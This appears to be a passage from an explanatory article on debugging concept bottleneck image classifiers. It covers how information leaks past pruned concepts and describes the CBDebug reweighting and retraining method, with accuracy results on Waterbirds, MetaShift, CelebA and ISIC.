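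### Information that remains after an edit

Even a weight of exactly zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores dogs. In the invented example, suppose that adding a dog to a photograph raises the dog score by 2 and the fur score by 1.5. Before the edit, the logit for "table" rises by

$$1.2 \cdot 2 + 0.3 \cdot 1.5 = 2.85$$

After pruning, it still rises by 0.45 through "fur", and rescaling doubles this to 0.9, nearly a third of the original effect. The user would also have to remove "fur" and any other concept on the list whose score changes when a dog appears, including near-duplicates such as "canine".

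Concept names are not a reliable guide to which concepts to remove. On CIFAR-10, Bénard and colleagues zeroed 13 positive concept contributions that made no sense for their classes, such as "ruminant" for birds and "fender" for dogs. The linear model's accuracy fell from 96.4 to 85.1 percent. Evidently, leakage had given these concepts' scores useful information that their names did not describe.

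In PCBM-h, the residual path can also carry information about the dog, and pruning does not change that path. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say this is why the hybrid gained less from editing in the ten controlled shifts. But in their user study, the hybrid gained 9.4 points and the plain PCBM 9.9, so the residual path does not always make edits much less effective. This may be because the residual learns mainly from images that the concept layer gets wrong. If "dog" already identifies every table in the training set, learning the dog again would barely reduce the residual's training error. A user can test a particular model by comparing the effect of an edit with and without the residual path.

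### Retraining after the removal

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes another problem with removing concepts. A model that relied heavily on the removed concepts may have ignored better ones during training, so it has little left to base its predictions on. Ordinary retraining lets it find replacements, but from the same biased images. After users removed background concepts such as "beach" and "forest" from a bird classifier, ordinary retraining brought in "water" and "bamboo".

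Their method, CBDebug, uses the removed concepts to find out which training images support the shortcut:

1. **Label.** Compute the scores $v_i$ of the removed concepts for every training image $i$.
2. **Reweight.** Make a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, so that they no longer depend on the removed concepts. Train a classifier to estimate the probability $\eta_i$ that a pair of label and scores comes from the shuffled copy, and give each image the weight $u_i = \eta_i/(1-\eta_i)$.
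3. **Augment.** Blend some of the low-weight images with a picture of a removed concept, three parts original to one part concept, and keep the class label.
4. **Retrain.** In a post-hoc CBM, fit only the last layer again with these images and weights.

The weight in the second step estimates a ratio of probabilities:

$$u_i \approx \frac{P(y_i)\,P(v_i)}{P(y_i, v_i)}$$

It is large for combinations that would be more common if the class and the removed concepts were unrelated. Results on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, show how well this works. The weights are based on the concepts one participant chose.

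| Training images | Number | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 |

Without weights, 95 percent of the landbirds and 5 percent of the waterbirds are on land. With weights, the shares are about 88 and 39 percent, so the bias is considerably smaller but still present. Weights calculated from the true backgrounds would make the shares equal, and a waterbird on land would get a weight of about 15. The scores of the removed concepts apparently identify the background only roughly.

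Enouen and Galhotra ran six debugging sessions with computer science graduate students. For post-hoc CBMs, they used Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the misleading cue is an indoor or outdoor scene. They report average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

| Post-hoc CBM | Waterbirds: average / worst group | Cats and dogs: average / worst group |
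|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.5 / 25.8 | 92.9 / 84.5 |
| Concepts removed | 61.2 / 13.9 | 89.0 / 73.9 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 66.9 / 33.2 | 93.1 / 84.4 |
| Removed, reweighting only | 80.0 / 55.6 | 93.1 / 87.3 |
| Removed, augmentation only | 64.5 / 25.9 | 92.6 / 86.3 |
| CBDebug | 73.6 / 51.9 | 93.4 / 89.3 |

Removal alone lowered worst-group accuracy by more than ten points on both datasets, which fits the failed reproduction better than the 2022 results. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that removal hurts these models because they use only 10 to 30 concepts. CBDebug doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, though the standard deviation over the six sessions was 16 points. Most of that gain came from reweighting, which worked better without the augmentation.

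In another test of CBDebug, a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose which concepts to remove. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the misleading cue was gender. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 percent, but average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 percent. The resulting model's five leading concepts for dark hair still included "granite", "mirror" and "house". On skin lesions from ISIC, with test sets designed to expose reliance on cues such as rulers and ink marks, AUROC rose from 0.393, which is worse than guessing, to 0.580, which is still too low for clinical use.

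Unlike pruning, retraining requires the original training images. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses influence functions to reduce the computation. These estimate how a model's parameters would change if it were trained without certain concepts. But this approximates ordinary retraining, so it may also bring in substitute concepts like "water" and "bamboo".

CBDebug also depends on people agreeing about which concepts are misleading. When two students reviewed the same post-hoc CBM, their agreement averaged 51 percent on Waterbirds and 45 percent on the cats and dogs. The method removes a concept from every class, whereas pruning can remove it from just one. If the classes included "table" and "dog sled", a user could prune "dog" for tables and keep it for sleds, but CBDebug in its current form would remove it from both.
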